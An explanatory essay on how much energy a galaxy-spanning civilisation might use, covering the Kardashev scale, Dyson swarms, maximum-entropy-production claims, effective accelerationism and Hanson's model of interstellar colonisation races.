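# Energy use by a galaxy-spanning civilisation and what it implies for AI safety

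## The Kardashev scale and what it means to maximise energy use

A galaxy-spanning civilisation is a hypothetical society of people, machines or both that has spread from its home planet to most of the stars in its galaxy and lives on their energy. Astronomers took up the idea around 1960, when they began to search the sky for other civilisations and had to guess what one might look like from far away. Economists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took it up later because, if a human society or an AI that humans built could one day spread through space, its demand for energy would bear on how people should handle AI now. Much of this discussion assumes that an advanced civilisation will "maximise its energy use". That phrase can mean at least four things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

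### Power, energy and waste heat

Physicists measure energy in joules, and power, the rate at which energy flows, in watts. One watt is one joule per second. A resting human body uses about 100 watts. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at 600.3 exajoules (about 6 × 10²⁰ joules, a 6 followed by twenty zeros). Averaged over the year, that is 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, or about 2,300 watts per person.

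Using energy changes its form but not its total amount. After a car burns a litre of petrol, the same amount of energy remains in the warm exhaust, air and road, but it can no longer drive the car. Free energy is the part of a store that can still do work, and this part does run out. For heat and light, a limit that goes back to the French engineer Sadi Carnot says that at most 1 − T_cold/T_hot of the energy can become work, with temperatures in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Sunlight has roughly the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,800 K, so a perfect collector that gave off its heat at 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, could turn about 95 per cent of the light into work.

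Energy used to do work ends up as heat too. Friction turns a motor's motion into heat, a computer's electricity warms its chips, and both machines overheat if the heat can't escape. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) applies this to machinery around a star and concludes that the machinery must eventually radiate away all the energy it consumes, except any it beams out of the system, for instance as radio waves. Anything that uses a lot of energy therefore also gives off a lot of waste heat.

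### Kardashev's three types

In 1964 the Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev published a paper on how extraterrestrial civilisations might transmit information. According to Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014), he wanted to know how powerful an alien radio signal would have to be for ordinary radio astronomy to detect it. Sending a great deal of information in all directions across the galaxy takes more power than all of humanity had in 1964, so Kardashev sorted civilisations by the power they could draw on.

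Ćirković (2016) reviews the scale's first half-century and reprints the original wording. A Type I civilisation has a technological level "close to the level presently attained on the earth" and consumes 4 × 10¹² watts. A Type II civilisation harnesses the output of its own star, 4 × 10²⁶ watts. A Type III civilisation has the energy of its own galaxy, 4 × 10³⁷ watts, or the output of a hundred billion Suns.

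Type I originally described humanity as it was in 1964. Most popular accounts now define it as a civilisation that uses all the sunlight falling on its planet. Gurses dates the earliest known use of this definition to 1994.

The numbers in use today go back to the American astronomer Carl Sagan, who in 1973 wanted finer steps. He set Type 1.0 at 10¹⁶ watts, Type 1.1 at 10¹⁷ and so on, and placed the civilisation of his day at about 0.7. Later authors turned his series into a formula, with P in watts:

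K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

The logarithm log₁₀ P is the power to which one must raise 10 to get P. For humanity at 2 × 10¹³ watts it is 13.3; take away 6, divide by 10, and K is 0.73. The same sum gives the other rungs:

| Source of power | P (watts) | log₁₀ P | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity today | 2 × 10¹³ | 13.30 | 0.73 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 17.23 | 1.12 |
| The Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 26.58 | 2.06 |
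| The Milky Way, in Kardashev's round figure | 4 × 10³⁷ | 37.60 | 3.16 |

Modern estimates of the Milky Way's light are nearer 10³⁷ watts, which raises K only to about 3.1. Because K changes so slowly with power, errors in rough inputs matter less, but large differences in power also look small. Humanity uses one five-hundredth of the power of a Type 1.0 civilisation, yet scores 0.73.

Kardashev also estimated that, with energy use growing at 1 per cent a year, humanity would reach Type II in 3,200 years and Type III in 5,800. Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, finds that world energy production grew by about 2 per cent a year between 1965 and 2024, though a straight line fits those six decades just as well as an exponential curve. Either way, the Type III date can't be right, because it leaves only 2,600 years to spread from one star across a galaxy about 100,000 light years wide,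 which would require travelling faster than light.

### Dyson's swarm

Four years before Kardashev's paper, the physicist Freeman Dyson described how a civilisation might capture the power of a whole star. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), he treated matter and energy as the limits on any growing species, and estimated that the solar system could supply the mass of Jupiter and the full output of the Sun.

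Three calculations were meant to show that building a sphere around the Sun to capture its light was not absurd. Population and industry growing at 1 per cent a year would expand a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart would need about 10³⁷ joules, which the Sun emits in 800 years. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance, would form a layer two to three metres thick, enough to live in and to hold the machinery for capturing sunlight.

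Dyson concluded that any intelligent species should be found living around its star in this way within a few thousand years of industrialising. His calculations support the claim that the material and energy are available, but the conclusion that a species would use them is much weaker because it rests on an assumption about population pressure. Dyson called this assumption a working hypothesis and added that he was not predicting what would happen in our own solar system.

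He mainly wanted to find such beings, including any that had no wish to send signals. From outside, their home would be a dark object about as large as the Earth's orbit, with a surface at 200 to 300 K. It would give off as much energy as the star hidden inside it, but as infrared radiation. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) points out that a large part of the energy must come out as waste heat whatever the builders intend, and that nobody need have planned the structure, which could grow out of the separate demands of many independent groups.

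*Dyson Spheres* (Wright, 2020) recounts that Dyson meant a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits, and that when readers pictured a solid ball around the Sun, he replied that such a shell was "mechanically impossible". One reason, which Wright explains, is that a star exerts no net pull on a rigid, perfectly spherical shell around it. Nothing would keep the shell centred, so without constant steering it would drift until it hit the star. The collectors in a Dyson swarm avoid this problem because each one orbits the star independently. A species that built swarms around every star in its galaxy would be Kardashev's Type III. Dyson took his idea lightly, calling it "a little joke" in a 2008 interview quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022).

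### Watts and what they achieve

Power is a sensible measure for astronomers because it determines what a telescope could detect. Ćirković defends the scale for this reason, as a rule of thumb for planning searches. The scale becomes misleading when people read it as a measure of progress.

Several of the critics Ćirković reviews would rank civilisations by something other than energy use. Kecskes sees a "bigger is better" error in the scale. Galántai would rank civilisations by the size of the disaster they could survive. Ćirković replies that nobody could observe such resilience from afar, and that the more resilient levels require spreading through space anyway. The British astrophysicist John Barrow ranked civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate, from building materials through genes and atoms down to the structure of space and time.

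The most telling objection for the question of energy use is Gurovich's simpler one, that a civilisation that wastes its energy gets the same rank as one that puts the same power to sophisticated use. Between 1965 and 2024, world power use rose from about 5 to 20 trillion watts, which moved K from 0.67 to 0.73. Since 1950, by Gurses's estimate, the energy a computer needs for one logic operation has fallen by a factor of about 500 billion. Hardly any of what people gained from computers in that time shows up in K. Gurses proposes counting operations per second instead, which is power divided by the energy each operation takes. A tenfold gain in efficiency then counts for as much as a tenfold gain in power.

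Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, tries something similar with machine computation. The recipe has four ingredients. Three of them multiply together to give the computing a civilisation can sustain:

C = f × P × η

Here P is total power, f is the fraction of it used for computing, and η is the hardware's operations per joule. Dividing C by the processing rate of one human brain gives the number of "brain-equivalents". Sharma sets η at 10¹² operations per joule, as a fair figure for 2026 hardware in real use, and the brain's rate at 10¹⁶ operations per second. If humanity put all its present power into computing, it would have about two billion brain-equivalents. A civilisation that used 1 per cent of 10¹⁶ watts for computing would have ten billion, and one that used the entire output of a star would have 3.8 × 10²².

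These numbers are rough. Published estimates of the brain's rate differ by a factor of a hundred, and Sharma does not claim that so many operations per second amount to a mind. Because η stays at its 2026 value on every rung, the table from planet to galaxy only restates Kardashev's ranking in different units. The other two variables are more informative. Data centres used about 0.24 per cent of the world's primary energy in 2024, mostly for work other than AI, so Sharma argues that machine cognition is currently limited by how people allocate energy, not by how much of it there is. Efficiency could also improve greatly. Sharma estimates that the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, does between 30 and 3,000 times as much computation per joule as current hardware.

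### Four meanings of "maximise"

Once power and achievement come apart, the claim that a civilisation would maximise its energy use needs unpacking.

It may be a claim about *reach*, meaning that the civilisation spreads as far as it can, measured by volume of space or number of stars. A fleet of probes that crossed the galaxy and then sat idle would score very high on this measure while using almost no energy.

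The claim that a civilisation maximises energy use may be about *power*, meaning that at each moment it uses as many watts as it can get. Kardashev ranked civilisations by their power use, and a search for waste heat could detect it.

The claim may instead be about the *stock*, the total free energy in joules that the civilisation controls, whether or not it uses any. Reach and stock usually rise together, since more stars mean more fuel, but extending reach might not add to the stock if collecting distant fuel takes more energy than the fuel provides.

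The last quantity is *yield*, which is what the civilisation gets out of its stock over all time. If P(t) is the power it uses at time t and ε(t) is the energy needed for one useful operation at that time, yield is the sum of P(t)/ε(t) over the whole future, with total energy use limited to the stock. What counts as useful depends on what the civilisation wants. Computation is the usual stand-in because its energy use has a physical lower limit. Under Landauer's limit, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature at which the computer releases its heat.

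Using more power can reduce the total amount of computing a civilisation gets from its fuel. Suppose a civilisation has a fixed store of fuel, 2.3 × 10¹¹ joules (the heat in roughly 7,000 litres of petrol), and one square metre of radiator facing cold, empty space. It uses all its fuel for computing, and its computers are perfect, so erasing each bit takes exactly the Landauer minimum energy. A radiator gives off heat at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. Doubling the radiator's temperature therefore lets the civilisation use sixteen times as much power, but it also doubles the energy needed to erase each bit.

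| | Cool radiator | Hot radiator |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 300 K | 600 K |
| Power | 460 W | 7,350 W |
| Fuel lasts | 16 years | 1 year |
| Bits erased per second | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Bits erased in total | 8 × 10³¹ | 4 × 10³¹ |

Throughout the first year, the hot civilisation uses more power and computes more bits per second than the cool one. It then runs out of fuel, having done half as much computation as the cool one eventually will.

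The example assumes that the radiator has a fixed size. With sixteen square metres the fast spender could stay at 300 K and lose nothing, so the conflict appears only where something limits how efficiently heat can be removed. The temperature of the sky is another such limit, which is why some authors think a civilisation should wait for a colder universe. The example also assumes perfectly efficient computers. By Gurses's figures, today's logic gates use about 60 million times the minimum energy required at the present temperature of deep space, so for now better chips matter far more than cooler radiators.

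Saving fuel for later also requires fuel that lasts. Hydrogen in a gas planet lasts for billions of years, so its owner can choose when to burn it. Stars give off light whether or not anyone collects it, and a civilisation that cannot store that energy gains nothing by letting it go past. Such a civilisation should build its collectors now, whether it wants to maximise power or yield.

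## The claim that physics drives civilisations to use ever more energy

Dyson assumed that population would keep growing, and concluded that a civilisation would expand from its planet to a swarm of energy collectors. Some physicists think the argument doesn't need that assumption. In their view, anything that depends on a flow of energy tends to increase that flow, including bacteria, forests and industrial economies. If so, a civilisation that lasted long enough would eventually use the power of its star, and later of its galaxy, whatever its members wanted.

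### From natural selection to a law of entropy

The idea began in biology in 1886, when the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann wrote that living things struggle for low entropy more than for raw materials or for energy as such. Entropy measures how far energy has degraded towards useless heat. When heat flows into surroundings at temperature T, their entropy rises by the heat divided by T, so a 1,000-watt heater in a room at 295 K produces about 3.4 joules per kelvin of entropy every second. Plants and animals live off the temperature difference between the Sun and the Earth.

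In 1922 the American scientist Alfred Lotka turned this into a claim about evolution. In Hall and McWhirter's account (*Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*, 2023), an organism can put spare energy towards whatever problem it faces, including reproduction, so organisms that capture and use energy faster than their rivals have an advantage. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* quotes Lotka's conclusion that selection will work "to increase the total energy flux through the system". Ecologists call this the maximum power principle.

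A machine that wastes almost no fuel usually runs very slowly, and one that runs flat out wastes most of its fuel, so useful power tends to peak at a speed in between. Howard Odum and Richard Pinkerton studied this trade-off in 1955 and proposed that, under the right conditions, the systems that survive are those that maximise power output, whether they are living or non-living.

Lotka reasoned about energy flows and mostly left out entropy, as *The Entropy of Entropy* points out. Rod Swenson made entropy central in 1989 with his "law of maximum entropy production". Under this law, any system out of equilibrium takes the path, or combination of paths, that uses up the available difference in temperature, voltage or concentration as fast as the constraints allow. The standard example is a thin layer of liquid over a heater. While the temperature difference is small, the liquid stays still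 and heat moves upward by conduction. Past a threshold, the liquid organises itself into rolling cells, which carry heat faster and so produce entropy faster.

According to a related principle, a system with enough freedom settles into the steady state that produces the most entropy. This principle concerns only where the system ends up, whereas Swenson's law concerns the path it takes. The principle has had some success with climates. In the 1970s Garth Paltridge calculated the temperatures that would maximise entropy production in the Earth's atmosphere, and they roughly matched the actual ones. Others have since made similar calculations for Mars and for Saturn's moon Titan.

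A rule about how a system changes at each moment can give a different prediction from a rule about its final state. A walker who always takes the steepest upward step may finish on a small hill, because reaching the highest summit may require going downhill first. Similarly, building collectors around a star would tie up energy for years before yielding a net gain, so a rule that a civilisation always dissipates energy as fast as it can at that moment gives no reason to expect it to build them.

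Extending this argument to galactic civilisations also requires treating technology as another structure that feeds on an energy flow. *Towards Pragmatist Thermodynamics* surveys work of this kind, including Eric Chaisson's ranking of organisms and machines by the energy that flows through each unit of their mass. Such rankings record a trend on one planet, but they can't show that a law of physics required it. Showing that would take an experiment.

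### Silver particles in alcohol

*Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin, 2026) addresses a circularity in arguments for the law. Whatever rate of entropy production a system reaches, a defender of the law can call it the maximum and say that constraints kept it from going higher. To avoid this, the three physicists chose a system whose maximum anyone can calculate beforehand.

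They suspended silver nanowires or flakes in isopropanol (an alcohol), put two steel needles 6 millimetres apart into each vial, and applied a voltage. At first the scattered silver hardly conducts. The electric field polarises the particles and pulls them into line, and with enough time a chain bridges the gap between the needles. The final drop in resistance takes less than a millisecond.

A fixed resistor sits between the voltage source and the vial. With a source voltage V, a fixed resistance R₀ and a sample resistance R, the current is V/(R₀ + R). It can never exceed V/R₀, and the total heat can never exceed V²/R₀. The heat released inside the sample alone follows a different formula:

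P_sample = V²R / (R₀ + R)²

This peaks when R equals R₀. At 80 volts with a fixed resistor of 500 kilohms, both common settings in the experiments, the formulas give the following:

| Sample resistance | Heat in the sample | Total heat | Share of maximum current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 kilohms (scattered silver) | 0.13 mW | 0.13 mW | 1% |
| 500 kilohms (matched) | 3.2 mW | 6.4 mW | 50% |
| 12 kilohms (good chain) | 0.3 mW | 12.5 mW | 98% |

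As a chain conducts better, the sample first gets hotter and then cools, while the whole circuit keeps producing more heat. Power in the sample therefore peaks before the circuit's total entropy production does. In the flake experiments, the system passed the peak in sample power and total entropy production kept rising, until nearly all the heat came from the fixed resistor.

In 21 runs with a single vial of flakes, the final current averaged 96.6 per cent of the calculated maximum. The main experiment put two vials in parallel behind one resistor, so that both had the same voltage. In a typical run at 80 volts, one vial formed a chain after about 19 seconds, and the current in the other dropped almost to zero and stayed there. In 14 of the 15 such runs that Han and colleagues list, one vial ended up with practically all the current. The total current averaged 97.6 per cent of the maximum.

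Once one vial conducts well, the voltage across both collapses, and the field in the slower vial becomes too weak to line up its particles. A small head start is enough to keep the other vial from forming a chain, because the time needed depends steeply on voltage. In the nanowire samples, that time varied roughly as the voltage to the power −6.5, so halving the voltage made the wait about ninety times as long.

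Some runs went differently. At 130 volts the winning chain broke after a couple of minutes, probably because of heating at the contacts between particles, and the other vial took over. At 300 volts both vials conducted, with 54 and 44 per cent of the maximum current, though each still lost current when the other gained it. Han and colleagues interpret this as showing that competitors can coexist when resources are abundant.

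### From the circuit to the Kardashev scale

Han and colleagues extend the result far beyond the silver chain. They describe life and its technology as dissipative structures like the chain, and call the climb up the Kardashev scale "not optional or cultural". An animal dissipates energy mostly inside its body, whereas people do so mostly in power stations, factories and data centres, which they compare to the mature chain moving its heat into the resistor. The world's energy supply per person is about 23 times what a human body uses.

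They then fit an exponential curve to about two centuries of world energy use, with growth of 1.5 per cent a year, and extend it into the future. On this curve, energy use matches the sunlight falling on Earth around 2600, the Sun's whole output around 4100 and the galaxy's around 5600. Elsewhere they estimate that moving from Type I to Type II takes 3,000 to 10,000 years, at least twice the roughly 1,500 years the curve gives. They also call the ascent inevitable and, a few lines later, only probable.

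The experiment supports much less than this. A current of 97 per cent of the maximum means that the chain's resistance was about 3 per cent of the fixed resistor's. A plain silver wire laid across the needles would have carried even more current. The experimenters set the maximum when they chose the voltage and the resistor, so any structure that conducts well will come close to it. The averages also cover only runs in which a chain formed, and some nanowire samples never formed one under nominally identical conditions.

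More interestingly, one chain usually suppresses the other. Han and colleagues argue that a final-state rule would predict two chains, because two in parallel conduct better than one, and so the result favours Swenson's path rule. The argument has some merit, but by Ohm's law, a second chain as good as the first would have raised the total current only from about 97.6 to 98.8 per cent of the maximum, which is less than the scatter between runs. The chain that suppressed the other was also simply the first to form, and nobody knows whether the other vial would have made a better one.

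If the power supply held the current I constant instead of the voltage, the heat in the sample would be I²R, and a chain that lowered the resistance would *reduce* it. The field would still pull the particles into line at the start, so a chain would probably form anyway and entropy production would fall. As Han and colleagues state Swenson's law, a system either minimises the driving potential or maximises entropy at the fastest rate. These are much the same under a constant voltage but can conflict under a constant current.

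Nobody knows what corresponds to the voltage and the resistor in a civilisation. Han and colleagues grant that the constraints are not fixed, because life can spread to other planets and stars. That brings back the circularity they designed the circuit to avoid. If laws, prices and people's wishes count as constraints, then a society that stops growing has also reached its maximum, and the physical law is compatible with every possible history. If they don't count, someone has to show why a physical law overrides them, and experiments on silver flakes can't settle that. One of the paper's examples is SpaceX's proposal for up to a million satellites as orbital data centres, which Elon Musk called a first step towards Kardashev's Type II. His use of the scale as a goal suggests that culture plays some part in the growth of energy use.

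The three physicists also report limits on the principle, but don't mention them when they discuss civilisations. They call the principle probabilistic. They found that flakes formed no chains below about 40 volts, and conclude that the principle may hold only where the driving force is strong enough to overcome disruptive effects such as gravity and thermal agitation. They acknowledge published papers against maximum entropy production, including those by Andresen, Zimmermann and Ross in 1984, Ross, Corlan and Müller in 2012, and Polettini in 2013. Defenders reply that these counterexamples fall outside the principle's range. If so, anyone who applies the principle to a galactic civilisation has to show that the civilisation is within that range.

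Their speculation about the far future is harder to defend. Beyond Type II, they suggest, the law should favour computers that are nearly reversible, meaning that they produce almost no entropy per operation. A civilisation using them would "thermodynamically camouflage" itself by giving off very little detectable heat, while supposedly still producing entropy at the maximum rate. But a civilisation that uses a star's full output must get rid of the same amount of power as heat. Efficient computers would let it do more with that power but would not reduce the heat. The most charitable reading is that the civilisation radiates the same power at a much lower temperature, which does carry away more entropy and would be harder to detect. Even so, a society with such efficient computers would need less power, and the disputed law is the only reason to expect it to use the surplus.

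Energy use could still grow through ordinary competition, in which groups that gather more energy displace groups that gather less. Lotka's original argument was of this kind. Unlike a law of physics that acted on every civilisation, it applies only where there are rivals.

### How long exponential growth can last

Whatever drives the growth, geometry limits it. Suppose a civilisation expands in all directions at c, the speed of light. After t years it fills a sphere with volume V = (4/3)π(ct)³, and the volume is growing at 4πc³t² per year. Dividing the growth by the volume gives the growth rate:

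(dV/dt) / V = 3/t

After 100 years of expansion the sphere's volume grows by 3 per cent a year, after 200 years by 1.5 per cent, and after 1,500 years by 0.2 per cent. So even at light speed, a civilisation can't increase its supply of stars by 1.5 per cent a year for more than about 200 years. Once the sphere is wider than the galaxy's disc is thick, the number of stars in it grows roughly with the square of its radius, and the annual growth rate drops towards 2/t, where t is the number of years since expansion began.

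A civilisation could delay the shortage by claiming stars early and leaving most of them unused. But if stars were as dense everywhere as they are near the Sun, demand that started at one Sun and grew by 1.5 per cent a year would exceed the output of every star the civilisation could have reached at light speed after roughly 1,100 years, at about 20 million Suns. Han and colleagues' curve rises from the output of the Sun to that of the entire galaxy, some hundred billion Suns, in about 1,500 years. The light-speed limit makes the last of their three dates impossible, and they note that the curve ignores relativity.

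*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) is by Nachtrieb and Smith, one at MIT's business school and the other at the rocket company Blue Origin. They start from today's energy demand and calculate when steady growth at a rate r would reach each of five limits. The time to each limit is a number k divided by r. Because k is a logarithm, a resource a thousand times larger adds only about 7 to k.

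Their last limit, which they name after the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, is the geometric limit calculated from how fast a civilisation must expand to meet demand. If its radius is X, its edge must advance at rX/3, which reaches the speed of light when X = 3c/r. At 1.5 per cent growth, that radius is 200 light years. By their figures, the stars within it give off about 130,000 times as much light as the Sun. The table gives the number of years from now to each limit, calculated from their values of k.

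| Limit | 1% growth | 3% growth | 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand equals all sunlight reaching Earth | 910 | 300 | 61 |
| Waste heat brings Earth to 100 °C | 1,000 | 330 | 67 |
| Ocean deuterium (fusion fuel) runs out | 1,900 | 680 | 150 |
| Demand equals the Sun's output | 3,100 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Growth requires expansion at light speed | 4,400 | 1,300 | 240 |

The waste-heat limit applies to sources such as deuterium, which add heat that would not otherwise be there. This heat would seriously harm people long before it boiled the oceans.

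The 15 per cent column is based on AI, whose electricity use has grown at about that rate over the past five years but made up only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. Applying the rate to all energy use from the start is a large exaggeration. However, starting the 15 per cent curve from data centres' small share of the world's primary energy adds only 40 years to each date, so waste heat would still reach the boiling limit in a little over a century.

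The argument depends on whether anything could grow by 15 per cent a year for that long. Nachtrieb and Smith assume this growth rate, and they list several reasons why it might fall: more expensive electricity, more efficient chips, a shift from training models to running them, and a shortage of human-written text to train on. They still treat solar power in space as the obvious next step if AI's growth continues, and describe the move to Type II or III as a looming engineering necessity. Their arithmetic fits at least as well with the conclusion that fast growth is temporary. If every source runs out within a few centuries of such growth, a society might stop before it builds anything around the Sun.

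Past energy use doesn't settle which of these will happen, because exponential and straight-line growth fit it about equally well, as Gurovich found. The best exponential curve rises by 2.01 per cent a year, and the best straight line by about 0.24 trillion watts a year. Both account for 98.7 per cent of the variation in the data. A formal comparison slightly favours the straight line, by 5.5 points, but the standard error is about 18, so the difference is too small to favour either. The exponential curve would reach the Sun's output around the year 3550, while the straight line would take 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years, more than a hundred thousand times the present age of the universe.

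That gap is a good reason to distrust both extrapolations. Gurovich goes further and calls observed growth sub-exponential, but this can't be established when the two curves fit the data equally well. Gurovich also notes that good years for energy use tend to follow good years, and that production fell in 2009 and 2020. These facts count against a model in which yearly changes are independent, but a long-run exponential trend can survive clustered booms and occasional recessions. They also make the estimate of 2.01 per cent less precise than its narrow error range suggests, as Gurovich acknowledges. Gurovich also accepts that the record covers only one civilisation over six decades, and that new technology or expansion beyond Earth could bring exponential growth back.

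The two centuries of data behind the 1.5 per cent curve are better evidence for exponential growth than Gurovich's sixty years. But two hundred years of growth at that rate multiplies energy use by only 20, while getting from today's power to the galaxy's requires a factor of about 10²⁴. Even a sixty-year forecast can be wrong. Besides his cautious 1 per cent, Kardashev's paper cited a forecast of 3 to 4 per cent annual growth over the following sixty years, and actual growth was about 2 per cent.

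### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that makes this supposed tendency a goal. In July 2022, two pseudonymous writers set out the physics behind it in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). The podcast Bankless identifies Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI company Extropic. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Jezos has admitted that his first announcement was partly a joke, but it caught the attention of prominent technology investors, including Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan.

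The argument begins with the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation. As Jezos and bayeslord understand it, futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy are exponentially more likely. In their account, life replicates because more consumers of energy dissipate more of it, and intelligence helps living things find new sources. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources, which makes capitalism a form of intelligence. These are claims about how the world works, but the notes also set a goal for e/acc, which is to speed the process up in keeping with the "will of the universe". In practice that means letting markets experiment, resisting heavy regulation of AI, and helping intelligence move out of biological bodies so that it can spread to the stars.

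The physical argument for this claim is shaky. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, works through Jeremy England's equations and finds no mistake in the derivation, but concludes that people stretch it too far. England built on a result by Gavin Crooks: a process that produces entropy S (measured in units of Boltzmann's constant) is e^S times as likely as its exact reversal. England used this to compare two possible futures of a system that an outside force keeps supplying with energy. Greater average dissipation makes a future more likely, but so do three other factors: being closer to equilibrium, being easier to reverse, and dissipating a similar amount along every route. For anything as complicated as a planet, nobody can calculate how these four factors balance.

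The essay's example is a tree on a sealed plot of ground. Sunlight turns into heat whether it strikes leaves or bare soil, so the tree adds almost nothing to the total, and the tendency to dissipate gives no reason to expect a tree. Mercury receives about as much sunlight in total as the Earth and has no life. The objection is weaker for a Dyson swarm, because most starlight would otherwise travel on through empty space, and a swarm that turned it into heat at room temperature would multiply its entropy about twentyfold. But dropping matter into a black hole produces vastly more entropy than any living thing could from the same matter, so if only entropy counted, the favoured future would be one in which matter falls into black holes. England's theory also does not apply to the universe as a whole, which has no outside supply of energy that we know of.

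Even if the physics were right, a natural tendency isn't good just because it exists. The essay gives the example of infant death, which was also a strong natural tendency, and which people chose to fight. A physical law would not need supporters either, so if supporters do make a difference, people have a choice and need a reason to choose growth.

The best reply is in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, though Jezos and bayeslord don't present it as one. Their case for seeking energy beyond the solar system starts with the words "In order to maintain" life and intelligence. Read this way, the argument starts from a value that most people share, the survival of life and minds, rather than deriving one from physics. It uses physics only to work out the means. Life and minds need free energy to keep going, and most of that energy lies outside the solar system.

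This answers the logical objection, but it means giving up e/acc's most distinctive claim. Someone who wants life to last has reason to secure a large stock of energy and get as much out of it as possible, but has no reason to use it up quickly and may have good reason to use it slowly. The argument also doesn't show that hurrying is wise, since a civilisation that destroys itself while trying to reach the stars does not help life last.

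It also leaves open whose life and intelligence should survive. Jezos and bayeslord say they have no particular loyalty to biological life. They dismiss the worry that unconscious machines might take over because they think conscious minds would outcompete such machines, but they give no evidence for this. The LessWrong essay objects that the best possible replicator or dissipator might be a mindless machine that makes paperclips.

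## Why competitors and goal-seeking agents might gather all they can

A civilisation might take all the energy within reach even if no law of physics requires it to. Rivalry could lead to this because the groups that spread fastest end up holding most of the territory. Planning could too, because energy helps with almost any goal, from making paperclips to keeping people alive. The economist Robin Hanson worked out the argument from rivalry in 1998, and AI researchers have developed the argument from planning since 2008. People often cite the two arguments together, but they lead to different predictions about how much energy a civilisation would hold and how fast it would use it.

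### Hanson's race between the stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) treats space as almost empty, with a few "oases" such as stars. A small spacecraft, or "seed", lands at an oasis and grows into a colony. The colony builds up resources for a while and then uses them to build new seeds, which fly to distant oases. Nobody enforces ownership of empty oases, so each one goes to whoever lands first.

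A colony that stays longer can afford more seeds, but its descendants set off later. Faster or tougher seeds cost more, so it can launch fewer of them. If a colony launches N seeds, and it takes A launches for one seed to survive the flight, then each colony founds on average

G = N / A

new colonies, as long as the oases ahead are empty. The speed of a lineage is the distance of one hop divided by the time from one landing to the next, which includes the stay as well as the flight.

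Suppose that G is 2 at the leading edge. A colony there could launch fewer seeds a little earlier and still replace itself. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. The process stops only when G has fallen to 1, because frontier colonies then have no surplus left to trade for speed. At that point, on average, just one of the seeds each frontier colony launches founds another colony.

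In a hypothetical example, two lineages each fly 100 light years at a time at half the speed of light, but one stays longer at each star.

| | Patient lineage | Hasty lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at each star | 1,000 years | 300 years |
| Flight | 200 years | 200 years |
| Average speed | 8.3% of light speed | 20% of light speed |
| Distance after 60,000 years | 5,000 light years | 12,000 light years |

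The hasty lineage passes the point 5,000 light years from home 35,000 years before the patient one gets there. Accidents will have delayed some of the hasty seeds, and those seeds' descendants will have been multiplying behind the front ever since, so the patient lineage will find many of the best stars taken.

The frontier is also extremely wasteful. If only one seed in a trillion survives a flight, halving the risk per light year raises the odds of survival to one in a million. A colony would therefore spend up to a million times as many resources on each of these tougher seeds.

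Hanson concludes that such colonists would leave much of what they pass unused. Colonists in a race invest only in projects that yield resources quickly, and capturing most of a star's light or extracting its matter may take too long. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind still have the pioneers' preferences, so they hurry after the front instead of settling down to use what is left. In an abstract he posted in March 1998, Hanson predicts lone untouched oases in almost lifeless regions, along with large numbers of used-up oases and crashed seeds.

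Selection for speed therefore maximises how far colonists spread, but it gives no reason to expect Dyson swarms, and a galaxy settled this way might rank far below Kardashev's Type III. This depends on starlight being slow to exploit, which Hanson assumes but doesn't show. A colony that started with one megawatt of collectors and doubled them every four years would capture the whole output of a Sun-like star in about 270 years, before the hasty lineage's seeds were due to leave. If doubling took ten years, capture would take about 680 years, and the seeds would leave first.

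### When the assumptions of the race fail

The race occurs only if many lineages decide for themselves. If one authority controlled every colony, it could order them all to go slowly, and no faster rival would exist to replace them. Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that whether our descendants strip their surroundings or disturb them as little as possible depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

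Selection also needs time, possibly a lot. Suppose a colony's capital is growing by 1 per cent a year when its seeds leave, and the colony sets aside 1 per cent of this capital to look after the star it leaves behind. Making up the difference takes about one extra year, or one year in 500 in the example above. After 60,000 years, this lineage would be only about 24 light years behind the pure racers over a distance of 12,000. The racers would win eventually, but the galaxy may be too small for the gap to matter much.

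Colonies may also drift from the values they inherit. Selection corrects this only at the front, where a colony that loses interest in speed drops back. In 1998 a correspondent on a mailing list objected that mutations would produce squatters who follow the pioneers and stay. Hanson found this plausible and said he had not modelled it, though he wasn't sure how much mutation to expect. The paper also allows for slower waves that live on what the first wave left. A wave at 79 per cent of the first one's speed covers about half the volume in the same time, since 0.79³ is 0.49. So if values drift, civilisations might gather much more of the galaxy's energy than Hanson predicts, and the ones gathering it would be in less of a hurry.

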